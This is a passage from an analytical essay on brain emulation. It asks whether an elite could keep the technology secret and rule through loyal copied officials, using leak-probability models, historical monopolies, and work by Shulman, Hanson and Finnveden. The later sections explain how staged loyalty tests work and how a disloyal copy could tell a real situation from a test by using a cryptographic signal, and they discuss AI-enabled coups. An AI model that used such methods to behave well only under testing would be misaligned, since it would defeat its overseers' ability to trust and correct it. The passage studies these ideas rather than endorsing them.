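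Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, more tentatively, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. If archives already held scans of thousands of people when the neuroscience was ready, thousands of different people could start at about the same time. If the scanner came last, its owner could choose the first few people and fill the available computers with their copies. But scanning first means neuroscience may come last, and Sandberg expects emulations to arrive suddenly in that case. A varied population would make a monopoly harder only if several groups held the scans, because one company with the whole archive could still decide whom to start.

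### Stolen computers and open research

Eckersley and Sandberg also think much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal.

Eckersley gave part of the reason in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). A billionaire who wants to build an organisation today has to find good managers, and may fail. An emulation could put new resources to work at once by copying itself, and the copies would share its goals, so a thousand times the resources could mean a thousand times the capacity. A thief who took over a data centre would gain a workforce as well as machines, and could use that workforce to break into the next data centre. Groups of emulations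 that feared this might attack first.

Such a theft would be harder if the 2026 cost estimates are right, because a thief would need about 20,000 processors to run one emulation, and the processors' owner would notice the loss. Hijacked home computers wouldn't work, because the processors must synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and a signal takes hundreds of times longer than that to cross an ocean and return. If an emulation needed only 15 processors, the danger would be much greater. A commenter in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum, says that an advanced AI would probably find emulations easy to hack or enslave.

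Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on computer security. If owners can keep their computers secure, they think publishing emulation technology is safer. Many groups could then build emulations, each limited to the computers it owned, and no group would have a long lead. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, publishing may be more dangerous, because a thief would get the method for free and could steal the computers to run it. Eckersley and Sandberg see some reasons to think security is achievable, so they tentatively favour open science and free software.

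However, this security has not yet been achieved. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley said that truly secure systems would probably require rebuilding hardware from the ground up. Processors leak information through their timing, power use and radio emissions, and many devices contain small components designed in the 1980s and 1990s that nobody has properly re-engineered to resist modern attacks. He also discussed the risk that, if every system used the same defences, one successful break-in would compromise them all. A monopolist with one standard design for all its data centres would run this risk. The case for openness therefore depends on someone finishing the necessary security work before emulation arrives.

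### Scientists, owners or the state

"The first builders" could mean the scientists who make emulation work, the investors who pay them, or the government that has authority over both. Two members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of transforming humanity through technology, argued about this in autumn 1998. Den Otter wrote that someone like Hitler could kill or enslave everyone else if he uploaded first, and that the first people to have the technology would almost by definition be the rich and powerful. Randall Randall replied that the rich and powerful don't spend much time in laboratories. The scientists and engineers who built uploading could do without their employers if it would let its first user do without the rest of humanity.

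Den Otter answered that owners would have security staff to watch the scientists. The builders of the first atomic bomb had worked under strict government supervision, and den Otter expected these scientists to be supervised too. Den Otter thought a group of scientists might keep the technology, but that most scientists had the wrong mentality and would "meekly hand over the tools for godhood to their masters."

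Randall had three objections. First, the guards would have to know enough to recognise a breach, which would put another layer of people between the owners and the technology. Second, a few engineers could never have built extra atomic bombs in secret, and "A-bombs do not manufacture more", but the point of an emulation is that it can be copied. Third, Randall saw no reason to think scientists were meeker than anyone else.

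Den Otter replied only to the objection about guards, arguing that most employees of a large organisation know their own speciality and have only a vague idea of the finished product, so a guard needn't understand it either. But den Otter then conceded that the first person to upload could be anyone with full access, enough intelligence to see what the technology could do, and the nerve to use it, and that this could easily be a scientist. Den Otter advised everyone else to be the first to upload, or at least among the first.

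The 2026 estimates support den Otter's view on who controls the machines. Engineers who left with all their knowledge would still need billions of dollars for a scan and tens of thousands of processors to run the emulation. Randall's point about copying becomes stronger as computing gets cheaper, because a small group could then run a copied emulation on its own equipment.

Whether the first builders gain a monopoly also depends on which technology comes last. If hardware comes last, the science will be well known by the time anyone can use it, and power will go to whoever owns the largest data centres. If neuroscience comes last, the people who make the final discovery will have knowledge their employers can't easily take from them, at least for a while. If scanning comes last, whoever owns the scanners will choose the first lineages of emulations.

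At present, a large company could hire much of the field for less than the price of the microscopes. According to Asimov Press' 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, the field's few hundred researchers work in scattered academic laboratories, and spending specifically on emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. The company would not be buying secrets, though, because Zanichelli and colleagues published their 175-page report with a cost calculator and data for anyone to use.

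A government could take over a company's data centres once the company succeeds, or control the project from the start, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Hanson argues that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban in one country would only delay emulation until another country developed it. A national monopoly faces the same difficulty, because a state can forbid only its own citizens to build emulations and would have to persuade or coerce everyone else.

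Den Otter's advice to be first also looks less attractive if the scan destroys the brain. The first person to upload would have to die, trust that the model was accurate, and then depend on whoever controlled the computers, so a cautious ruler would let someone else go first. Hanson suggests that many early uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, because legal permission to experiment on their brains might be easier to get. The first lineage could then descend from someone who had no part in the project and owed its owners only for starting the emulation.

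## How long could the technology be kept secret?

A lead in emulation lasts only until rivals can make emulations too, so a group that wanted to rule alone might try to hide four things: that emulation works, how to do it, the emulations' saved states, and which officials are emulations. Some of these would be much easier to hide than others.

### Four secrets and how they get out

Outsiders who watched what a group bought and whom it hired could work out that it had made brain emulation work. An order for thousands of microscopes would be hard to miss. A halt in publishing can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked for recent articles on nuclear fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. According to the Linda Hall Library, Flyorov concluded that both sides were working on a bomb and wrote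 to Stalin proposing a Soviet one. Brain emulation is such a small field that researchers would notice if many of their colleagues stopped publishing. The computers would be easier to hide, because one emulation would use only about one in 2,000 of the world's AI processors.

The group might only have to keep the technology secret until it took power. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, repeats the philosopher David Coady's point that many plots succeed with temporary and imperfect secrecy.

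The elite would have to keep the method of brain emulation secret for generations. In that time, an employee could take it to a rival, a spy could steal it, or other scientists could discover it for themselves.

Nobody could recreate an emulation's saved state through research, because research could not reproduce a particular person's memories. Outsiders could get a copy only if someone stole it or handed it over. At 3 petabytes, it would fill about 100 large hard drives or take four weeks to send over a 10-gigabit line, so guards would have a fair chance of catching a thief. But copying leaves the original in place, so if the guards miss the theft, they may never learn of it.

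An emulated official who worked by letter and video could pass for a living person for some years. People might become suspicious if two departments gave oddly similar answers, or if the official never slept. After eighty years in office, nobody would believe the official was an ordinary human.

### A simple model of leaks

Suppose $N$ people know a secret and each has a small chance $p$ of giving it away in any year, by accident or on purpose. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does so in $t$ years is

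$$S = (1-p)^{Nt} \approx e^{-Npt}$$

Doubling the number of people therefore does as much harm as doubling the time.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a very similar formula and estimates $p$ from three American scandals. The first was PRISM, the National Security Agency's (NSA) internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin became the cure. The third was misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory, which became public six years after a scientist there began warning managers. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and took the organisation's whole staff as $N$. This gave yearly leak chances of 4.1, 4.2 and 245 in a million per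 person. Grimes used the lowest, to be generous to the conspirators.

The formula gives these chances of keeping a secret for a century:

| People who know | $p$ = 4 in a million | $p$ = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | 78% |
| 100 | 96% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 67% | almost 0 |
| 10,000 | 2% | almost 0 |

Between 1,500 and 4,000 people might work on a human scan. If they all knew its purpose and kept their jobs, the lower leak rate would give a 20 to 55 percent chance of keeping the technology secret for a century. The higher rate would give a 38 to 69 percent chance of keeping it secret for the first year.

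The estimate of $p$ therefore matters a great deal, and it is weak. One of the published criticisms doesn't affect the table. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016), a reader of the journal, noticed that the original formula let the chance that a secret had already come out fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction*, and the results for a constant number of people stayed the same.

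The headcounts are a more serious problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that the figure of 30,000 for PRISM covers everyone at the NSA, including the janitors, though only hundreds of people or even tens may have known. If 300 knew, $p$ would be about 400 in a million, a hundred times Grimes's figure. The chance of exposure in the formula also doesn't depend on how long the secret has already been kept, as *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, makes explicit. With a constant staff, a secret is as likely to come out in its ninetieth year as in its first. A real staff might become more careless over time, or more loyal.

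Grimes also assumed that any leak exposes the secret. Hagen objects that people often ignore leaks. In 2006 a telephone technician, Mark Klein, alleged that AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. So $p$ measures how often someone convinces the public, and people may leak more often than that. A rival laboratory is much easier to convince, because it can test a stolen method. Even an accurate $p$ from public scandals would therefore probably be too low for a technical secret.

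### When the staff are copies

Copies of one engineer don't act independently, so an elite that fills 1,000 posts with them might reduce the risk of a leak. If leaking depends only on character, the copies count as one person. Assuming each person has a four in a million chance of leaking each year, the chance of a leak within a century would fall from 33 percent for 1,000 different people to 0.04 percent for the copies. But if leaking depends on circumstances, such as a misdirected file or a cruel order, 1,000 copies in different posts are about as risky as 1,000 strangers.

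Both probably matter. Let $a$ be the yearly chance that any one copy leaks by accident, and $d$ the yearly chance that a lineage turns against the regime. With $N$ copies of $M$ originals,

$$S \approx e^{-(Na + Md)t}$$

Suppose a staff of 10,000 is copied from 20 people, and accidents and defections each have a chance of two in a million a year. The chance of keeping the secret for a century is then 13 percent, compared with 2 percent for 10,000 different people. Almost all the remaining risk comes from accidents, which choosing trustworthy people to copy doesn't prevent. Running the staff at five times human speed adds to this risk, because it gives them five times as many working hours in which to make a mistake.

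The formula also treats every leak as equally bad, but a deliberate leak by copies could be far worse than one by ordinary staff. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* uses Charles Pigden's term "defectible" for a conspiracy whose members would lose little and gain a lot by exposing it. People weigh such gains and losses differently, so a foreign government's offer of asylum might attract one or two members of an ordinary staff. Copies would all weigh the offer in much the same way, so it might attract none of them or nearly all. Officials can dismiss a single whistleblower as a crank, but not a thousand who leave in the same week with documents from every department. The rulers could test the copies' loyalty beforehand, but only against offers they had thought of.

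### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Soviet scientists already knew much of the physics. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that the research organisation Rand studied papers published in 1939 and 1940 and found that Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced as any country's. According to an archive note from the University of Maryland, two physicists in Ukraine who did not know of the secret Western work wrote a letter explaining how to build a bomb.

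Spies supplied much of the rest. A source in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, later gave the Soviet Union essential information about implosion, a method of setting off the bomb. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, began volunteering information in November 1944. Wellerstein (2015) writes in *Why spy?* that security officers listened to telephone calls and read the mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos. OSTI, an information office of the US Department of Energy, says that Fuchs confessed in January 1950, largely because of intercepted Soviet messages, and that Hall's name became public only in the mid-1990s.

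The leak model fits this case poorly if $p$ is four in a million. In November 1950, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, Papers Past). With 150 people, the chance of even one leak in five years would be about one in 330, but there were at least two. Two leaks in that time imply a $p$ of about 2,700 in a million. Many more people must have known something useful during the war. If 1,500 did, $p$ would be about 270 in a million, close to Grimes's estimate for the FBI laboratory.

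In Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, the historian John Earl Haynes says that some atomic spies were communists and others thought war was less likely if no country had the bomb to itself. Scientists who worked for an emulation monopoly would have a similar reason to betray it.

But without the leaks, the American monopoly might have lasted only six years instead of four. The commission's chairman thought Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years, and the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years for the spies together. Houghton writes in a thesis on atomic intelligence that the Soviet bomb took half the time the Americans had predicted. An elite that relied on secrecy might likewise not learn that its monopoly was over until a rival demonstrated an emulation.

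Britain tested a nuclear bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly since then, although the basic physics is in textbooks. Enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make, and the plants that make them are hard to hide from inspectors.

### Rediscovery without a leak

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented it and kept it secret, as one of them, James Ellis, recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. Ellis proved it was possible in an internal report of January 1970, and in November 1973 Clifford Cocks found a practical method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT described essentially Cocks's method, now called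 RSA, in April 1977.

GCHQ's monopoly on the idea therefore lasted about six years, and its monopoly on the practical method less than three and a half. It ended without a leak. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work. GCHQ kept secret that it had been first until 1997, according to the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*.

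A model of the monopoly must therefore include rediscovery. If outsiders have a chance $r$ of finding the method in any year, the monopoly survives $t$ years with probability $e^{-(Np+r)t}$. If they take six years on average, $r$ is one sixth, and the monopoly has less than a 2 percent chance of lasting a generation, even if no insider ever leaks the method.

Emulation would probably take longer to rediscover than public-key cryptography, because it requires equipment such as microscopes, which Diffie and Hellman did not need. But GCHQ's secret was protected by the belief that such cryptography was impossible. Ellis writes that there had been "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible". Then he read an old Bell Telephone report about hiding speech under noise added by the listener, which made him think it might be possible, and he found the proof in a few minutes. Emulation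 researchers already think their goal is possible, and they publish their progress, as Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively advise. A company that took the last step in secret would be hiding only that step, and other groups would be working on it too.

### Monopolies that relied on more than secrecy

Greek fire, a burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at enemy fleets, is the best historical case for a long monopoly. Charles (2026), in *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire*, dates its use from about 673 to at least the 1180s, or some twenty generations. In the tenth century the emperor Constantine VII wrote that nobody must teach it to another nation. He added that fire from heaven had consumed a governor who betrayed the secret.

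Secrecy was only part of what protected Greek fire. The weapon needed the right liquid, equipment to heat and pressurise it, the tube, and a trained crew, and each specialist knew only one part. In 814 the Bulgars captured 36 of the tubes and some of the liquid but couldn't use them. A reconstruction in 2002 used a light crude oil from the region between the Black Sea and the Caspian, so a rival with the recipe might still have lacked the oil. Charles suggests that the Byzantines stopped using the weapon because they either forgot how it worked or lost access to the oil. Dividing the knowledge among specialists may have helped to keep it from enemies, but would also have made it easier to lose. An elite with emulations could prevent this loss by storing a saved state of every expert, but it would then have more saved states to guard.

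The Byzantine monopoly on Greek fire lasted much longer than the rulers who held it. Michael II used Greek fire to defeat the fleet of the rebel Thomas the Slav in 821. But this naval weapon had not protected his predecessor from a palace coup only months earlier, when Michael's supporters murdered him and made Michael emperor.

Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians reject the popular story that the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers from 1603 to 1868, made firearms disappear. The story comes mostly from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin. According to Enomoto, villagers seem to have owned more guns than warriors did. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, for example, villagers had more than 1,000 and warriors had 200. Farmers used them to hunt and to protect crops. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, argues that guns became an ordinary part of a peaceful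 society, as farm tools for some people and ceremonial objects for others.

Japan's shoguns controlled gunmaking even though it wasn't secret. In 1607 they tried to confine it to one town, where they forbade the gunsmiths to share their methods and later paid them whether or not they made any guns. Farmers needed gun licences. Regional lords had to spend much of their time in the capital and leave their wives and heirs there, in effect as hostages. Japan also fought no foreign wars between the 1630s and the nineteenth century, so no enemy forced the shoguns to improve their weapons or distribute more of them, and gun design hardly changed. When American warships arrived in 1853, the shoguns could no longer keep foreigners out, and the regime fell 15 years later.

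A government could try the same with emulation by letting everyone know how it works and licensing the machines. At current prices this seems more promising than secrecy, because inspectors could search for the microscopes and processors that a rival would need. Cheaper computing would make their job much harder. Licensing would also fail if a foreign country kept improving the technology, unless the government could control that country too.

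### Secrets that never came out

Historians know about all these cases. As Hagen also objects to Grimes, nobody can count the secrets that were never exposed, so a sample of exposed ones will make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Grimes accepts that this may bias $p$ upwards but thinks the true figure is probably higher anyway, because the other assumptions favour the conspirators.

To estimate the bias roughly, suppose that for every exposed programme like PRISM, nine others of the same size stayed secret for just as long. The chance of exposure in that time would be 10 percent instead of Grimes's 50 percent, and $p$ would be six to seven times lower. The error in the headcount has the opposite effect and could be a factor of a hundred for PRISM, so Grimes may well be right, at least about that case.

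Historians could get a fairer sample from secrets that their keepers eventually chose to release, as GCHQ did. They could take every file that an archive opens on a fixed schedule and count how many of the secrets had already leaked. This sample would still miss the files that officials destroyed.

The missing cases probably matter less for technologies that governments use openly. Greek fire burned ships in front of thousands of witnesses, so a similar weapon would be hard to overlook in the historical record. But a technology that a few people used quietly for their own advantage, such as an emulated adviser known only to a handful of ministers, could be missing from the record altogether.

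## Would copied officials stay loyal?

An elite that kept all its technical secrets could still fall to a palace coup, as Michael II's predecessor did. Soldiers, police officers and clerks can refuse an order or start taking orders from someone else. A ruler with emulations might avoid this danger by filling those posts with copies of a single trusted person.

### Why rulers need supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers to stay in power, and all of them can stop cooperating. It argues that a leader whose AI staff obeyed nobody else would no longer need human supporters. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the leader could eventually replace even the allies who had helped in the coup. Emulations that did the same jobs with the same loyalty would have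 the same effect.

People's ability to refuse orders protects democracies and threatens dictators. Carl Shulman, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that democracies survive partly because many of the people a coup would need choose not to join it. In a dictatorship, the same independence lets officers remove the dictator. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) notes that some rebellions succeed because the army or security forces start them or stand aside. If loyal machines did those forces' work, rebels would have to be strong enough to defeat the machines.

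Emulations are software, however, and need robots to do physical work. *AI-Enabled Coups* assumes robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. Without such robots, the people who repair the power stations and data centres could still bring down a government of emulations by refusing to work. If the world's AI processors can run only about 2,000 emulations, as the 2026 estimate suggests, an elite could fill its most sensitive posts with copies but would also need people for the rest.

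Emulations also differ from AI in where their loyalty comes from. AI developers try to train a system to behave as they want, whereas an elite with emulations starts with an adult who already has opinions, ambitions and perhaps a family. The elite may not know enough neuroscience to change those opinions and ambitions, so it has to choose someone who is likely to stay loyal.

### How to make a loyal staff

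Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how an elite might keep copied officials loyal. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion to further the group's aims.

The rulers would first look for someone who supports them and doesn't mind being deleted. Shulman thinks such people already exist. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity matters rather than personal identity, which would make deletion easier to accept. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a traveller would survive if a machine destroyed her body and built an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that she would die. Other people might accept deletion for a cause. A soldier who would die for her country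 once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on with her life.

The survey is weak evidence of what an emulation would do. The philosophers answered a question about a traveller with one successor, as Shulman notes, not about a copy who faces deletion while its siblings carry on. Their answers also had no consequences for them.

The rulers would then scan their candidate, save a state of the emulation and test copies of it. They might offer one copy a bribe, order another to fire on a crowd, and invite a third to join a plot. They could watch each copy's software as well as its behaviour. Once they trusted the saved state, they could start as many copies from it as their computers allowed. Shulman imagines billions of them staffing "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force". Each copy would work only briefly before a fresh one from the same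 state replaced it, so that its views had no time to change. He adds that such officials could enforce a liberal constitution or an international treaty as well as a tyranny.

The method could also make officials more productive. People's performance varies a lot over time, so an employer could save an emulation when it is working at its best and start a fresh copy for every short task. Shulman suggests this might increase output several-fold for jobs that take less than an hour. For those jobs, a ruler wouldn't have to give up efficiency to get loyalty.

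### What the tests could miss

Suppose 10,000 copies each face a different staged temptation and none gives in. By a standard statistical rule, the testers could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of betrayal is below about three in 10,000. A million officials who each faced one real temptation a year might still commit up to 300 betrayals a year between them. This figure assumes that the staged temptations resemble the real ones.

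The copies would presumably know that their rulers test them in staged situations. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects emulations in unusual circumstances to suspect they are in a simulation and so behave especially loyally. This would help the rulers as long as copies couldn't tell a real crisis from a test. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that testers could usually keep copies unsure, because testers at least as clever as a copy would notice any flaw in the staging that the copy could.

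But testers can't fake everything. A long war would take too much computing to stage convincingly. A disloyal copy could also wait for a signal the testers couldn't produce. For example, an outside ally could multiply two enormous prime numbers and publish the product. If the copy later saw the two primes, it could multiply them to check and know that the message was real, because the testers could not have calculated them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest closely supervising a system whenever it encounters something this unusual, and using tools that read its thoughts. For emulations, those tools would depend on neuroscience that the elite may lack.

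How much frequent replacement helps depends on how people turn against a regime. Suppose each copy has a constant one in 100,000 chance of turning on any day. In a staff of a million, about ten copies turn every day, however often the rulers replace them. With daily replacement, each disloyal copy has half a day to act on average, so about five are at work at any moment. With yearly replacement, the average is about 1,800. If people instead become disloyal only after months of accumulated grievances, daily replacement might prevent nearly all disloyalty.

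Five isolated traitors are much less dangerous than 1,800 who have had time to find one another, but in some posts one traitor is enough. Della Lu needed only a moment to knock the trigger out of her superior's hand.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He doubts that shared values bring as much coordination as Shulman expects. In both biology and business, successful systems enforce loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. A team shares more values than a nation does. Even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. For example, two copies of a loyal general might both march to defend the capital and leave the border open because neither knew what the other was doing.

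Hanson also questions whether anyone can hold a mind's values fixed while the rest of it adapts. If two copies adjust to different jobs, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. He thinks making people even more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility, because evolution and culture have long fitted them to work in loyal teams.

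His objection about learning seems the most serious for a government. A customs clerk could be reset every morning and still do the job, but a diplomat would lose three years' knowledge of a foreign ministry. Shulman's answer is to save a new state once a copy has learned the job, and to make further copies from that. But the new state is a slightly different person, so the rulers must test it again. If each update has a 1 percent chance of introducing an undetected change in loyalty, the chance of getting through a century of yearly updates without one is only 37 percent. With one update a decade the chance is 90 percent, but the officials' knowledge may be ten years out of date.

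Separate updates for different jobs create another problem. Hanson sees no easy way to merge a copy that has learned engineering with one that has learned finance into a single mind with both skills. The rulers would have to either use one generalist everywhere, who would be worse at each job than the best specialist, or test and store a growing number of specialists. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) discusses artificial connections between brains that might, at the extreme, merge several minds into one. The process is hypothetical, and merging two officials to combine their skills might also combine their doubts.

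Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of what Shulman wants more easily. An emulation could agree, before anyone copied it, that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. The copies would need to accept such deals peacefully, which demands much less than devotion to a superorganism. They would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft or enslavement by other lineages, so applying the same rules within a lineage would take little extra effort.

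This argument is good for factories and offices but weaker for soldiers and police. Courts enforce contracts, and officers who seized the government would control the courts too, so an elite would still want its soldiers and police to be loyal. An elite with a monopoly on emulation could also tolerate more inefficiency than the competing firms Hanson has in mind, unless it had a foreign rival.

In *The Age of Em*, published five years later, Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work in an emulation economy, because they cut costs by a factor of two or three, though they lose the chance to learn from their tasks. He also thinks strong central rulers become more feasible, partly because they can put such copies in posts that require great trust. He still disagrees with Shulman, mostly about scale. He thinks copies who do similar jobs may coordinate a little better, but he sees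 no reason for this to spread to a whole civilisation.

In the same book, Hanson expects favouritism within a lineage to cause more trouble than family favouritism does now, so emulations would need strong policies against it. This favouritism could endanger the ruler, because a lineage that filled the whole police force might be loyal mainly to itself.

### Storing a mind for a billion years

If every official starts from one saved state, the rulers have to keep that state intact. *AGI and Lock-in* treats this as one of the easier parts of preserving an institution's values, because computers can detect and correct errors in stored data. In an online reply to a reader, Finnveden calculated what it would take to preserve a petabyte for a billion years.

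The calculation takes a published error rate for computer memory, which works out at about $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ errors per bit per day. The computer stores $N$ copies of each bit. Once a day it compares them and resets all $N$ to the majority value, so the information is lost only if most of the copies flip on the same day. If $p$ is the daily error rate, $D$ is the number of days and $k = (N+1)/2$ is the smallest majority, then the chance that a bit survives is approximately

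$$S = e^{-\binom{N}{k}p^kD}$$

The term $\binom{N}{k}$ counts the ways to choose which $k$ copies flip. A billion years is about $3.65 \times 10^{11}$ days, which gives these results:

| Copies of each bit | Chance of losing a given bit | Wrong bits expected in a petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | about half of them |
| 3 | 1 in 4 billion | 2 million |
| 5 | 1 in 80 billion billion | 0.0001 |

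With five copies of each bit, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99 percent chance of surviving without an error. To guard against accidents such as earthquakes, Finnveden adds complete backups in different places, for a total of five sites. If each site has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on any day, and someone replaces any failed site within a day, there is about a 99.96 percent chance that at least one site is always working. Keeping five copies at each of five sites means storing 25 times the original data.

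Storing a saved state for only a few generations requires far fewer copies. By the same formula, three copies of each bit would leave an average of 0.6 wrong bits in a 3-petabyte saved state after a century. The calculation assumes that society keeps supplying electricity and replacing worn-out drives. An elite that went without electricity for long enough would probably lose its archive.

### What the founder would say now

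A perfect copy of a founder's mind preserves what the founder thought on the day of the scan, but not how those views apply to things that didn't exist then. Suppose the founder held that nobody may run an emulation without permission. Eighty years later, someone trains an AI on a dead woman's diaries until her friends can't tell it from her. The officials have to decide for themselves whether the rule covers this AI, because the founder's scanned mind doesn't contain an answer.

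Officials could restart a founder's saved mind and ask it questions, which they can't do with a written constitution. *AGI and Lock-in* contrasts this with the Bible, which contains too little information to determine what its writers would have thought about modern technology. The founder's views would not have drifted while the mind was stored. But the founder would have to learn about eighty years of events before answering, and that could change those views or at least bias the answer.

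To detect drift, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest starting several copies and briefing each one differently, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some could advise on how to brief the others, and then all of them could discuss the question. If their answers depend on something they agree should be irrelevant, such as which argument they heard first, the institution has probably found drift. Another sign would be if a short, faithful summary of an informed copy's reasoning convinced a less informed copy that the informed one had broken a rule the less informed one never wanted broken.

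For everyday work, the paper proposes resetting officials often and testing them again as they learn. Some jobs, such as research, need a long memory. In those jobs, copies who have spent less time on the subject would have to approve each new idea or design. These supervisors might not recognise every mistake, but they could block an obviously dangerous action. This partly answers Hanson's objection about learning, since the specialist can keep its knowledge. But it doesn't solve the problem in Reich's "The Cookie Monster" of how to catch what a clever researcher has hidden.

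Supervisors might judge that a certain argument corrupts the copies every time they hear it. A cautious institution could then forbid anyone to consider that argument and settle for a safe but imperfect answer to the question it addressed. It could go further and stop philosophy, or even all technological progress, so that few new questions arose, though this would probably be too risky for an elite with rivals.

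Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure of this than they are about storage. They think it more likely than not that an institution could get rid of any internal drift it wanted to. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are also writing more about AI than about emulations, and they consider emulations harder to keep stable because human values drift in unnecessary ways, so their confidence should be lower still for a government of copied people. They add that frequent resets and some of the tests would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds.

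### When all the copies make the same mistake

One proposed remedy for random drift is a majority vote. Many copies with slightly different backgrounds judge a question separately, and the institution follows the majority. Computers protect stored bits in a similar way, which works because errors in different bits are almost independent. But copies of a person share a childhood, an education and every prejudice the person had when the rulers saved them, so many of their errors will coincide.

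Suppose that a shared blind spot misleads every copy in 5 percent of decisions, and that in the rest, each copy has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong. A single copy will be wrong in 14.5 percent of decisions. A majority vote among five copies reduces this to 5.8 percent, but adding more copies can't reduce it below 5 percent. The copies will also vote unanimously whenever the blind spot misleads them, so the rulers may feel most confident about decisions that are wrong.

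Enemies could search for these blind spots. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that someone could experiment on exact copies of a mind, perfect a psychological attack and use it on all the other copies. A thief with one saved state could rehearse such attacks in private, and would need to find only one that the rulers' tests had missed.

Drawing guards from several lineages, each copied from a different person, would make a ruler less likely to lose the entire guard at once. If an attack has a 5 percent chance of turning any given lineage, a guard copied from one person has a 5 percent chance of turning all at once. If the guards come from five lineages and the attack must turn at least three to succeed, its chance falls to about 0.1 percent, assuming the lineages fail independently. However, the chance that at least one lineage turns rises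 to 23 percent, so the ruler would face small mutinies more often. The lineages might also form alliances. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of lineages to dominate politics in many emulation cities and firms.

Ordinary armies already have this kind of variety. Some soldiers will fire on a crowd and others won't, so an army is harder to command but also harder to corrupt all at once. A ruler who removes the variety to get obedience also loses that protection against corruption.

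### Loyal people who gain power

The rulers will probably choose someone who has proved loyal in a subordinate position. That record is weak evidence of how the person would behave in command of an army, and weaker evidence of how they would behave with ten thousand copies of themselves in that army. A human plotter has to approach other officers, any of whom may report the plot, but a copy who decides that the ruler must be removed can guess, without asking them, that other copies with similar experiences are reaching the same conclusion.

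The rulers could test whether copied officials would stay loyal by giving copies years of simulated power. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions tests in which a person spends years in various environments. At the 2026 estimate of $350 million a year for one emulation, a ten-year test would cost $3.5 billion, so the rulers would need much cheaper computers to run many tests.

The elite could instead make sure that no copy held power for long. But a government needs someone who remembers last month's decisions and knows why the previous minister made them. If all the other officials forget, that person becomes very hard to replace. Supervisors with less experience could stop an order to hand weapons to rebels, but they would find it harder to notice a series of reasonable appointments that happened to favour one faction.

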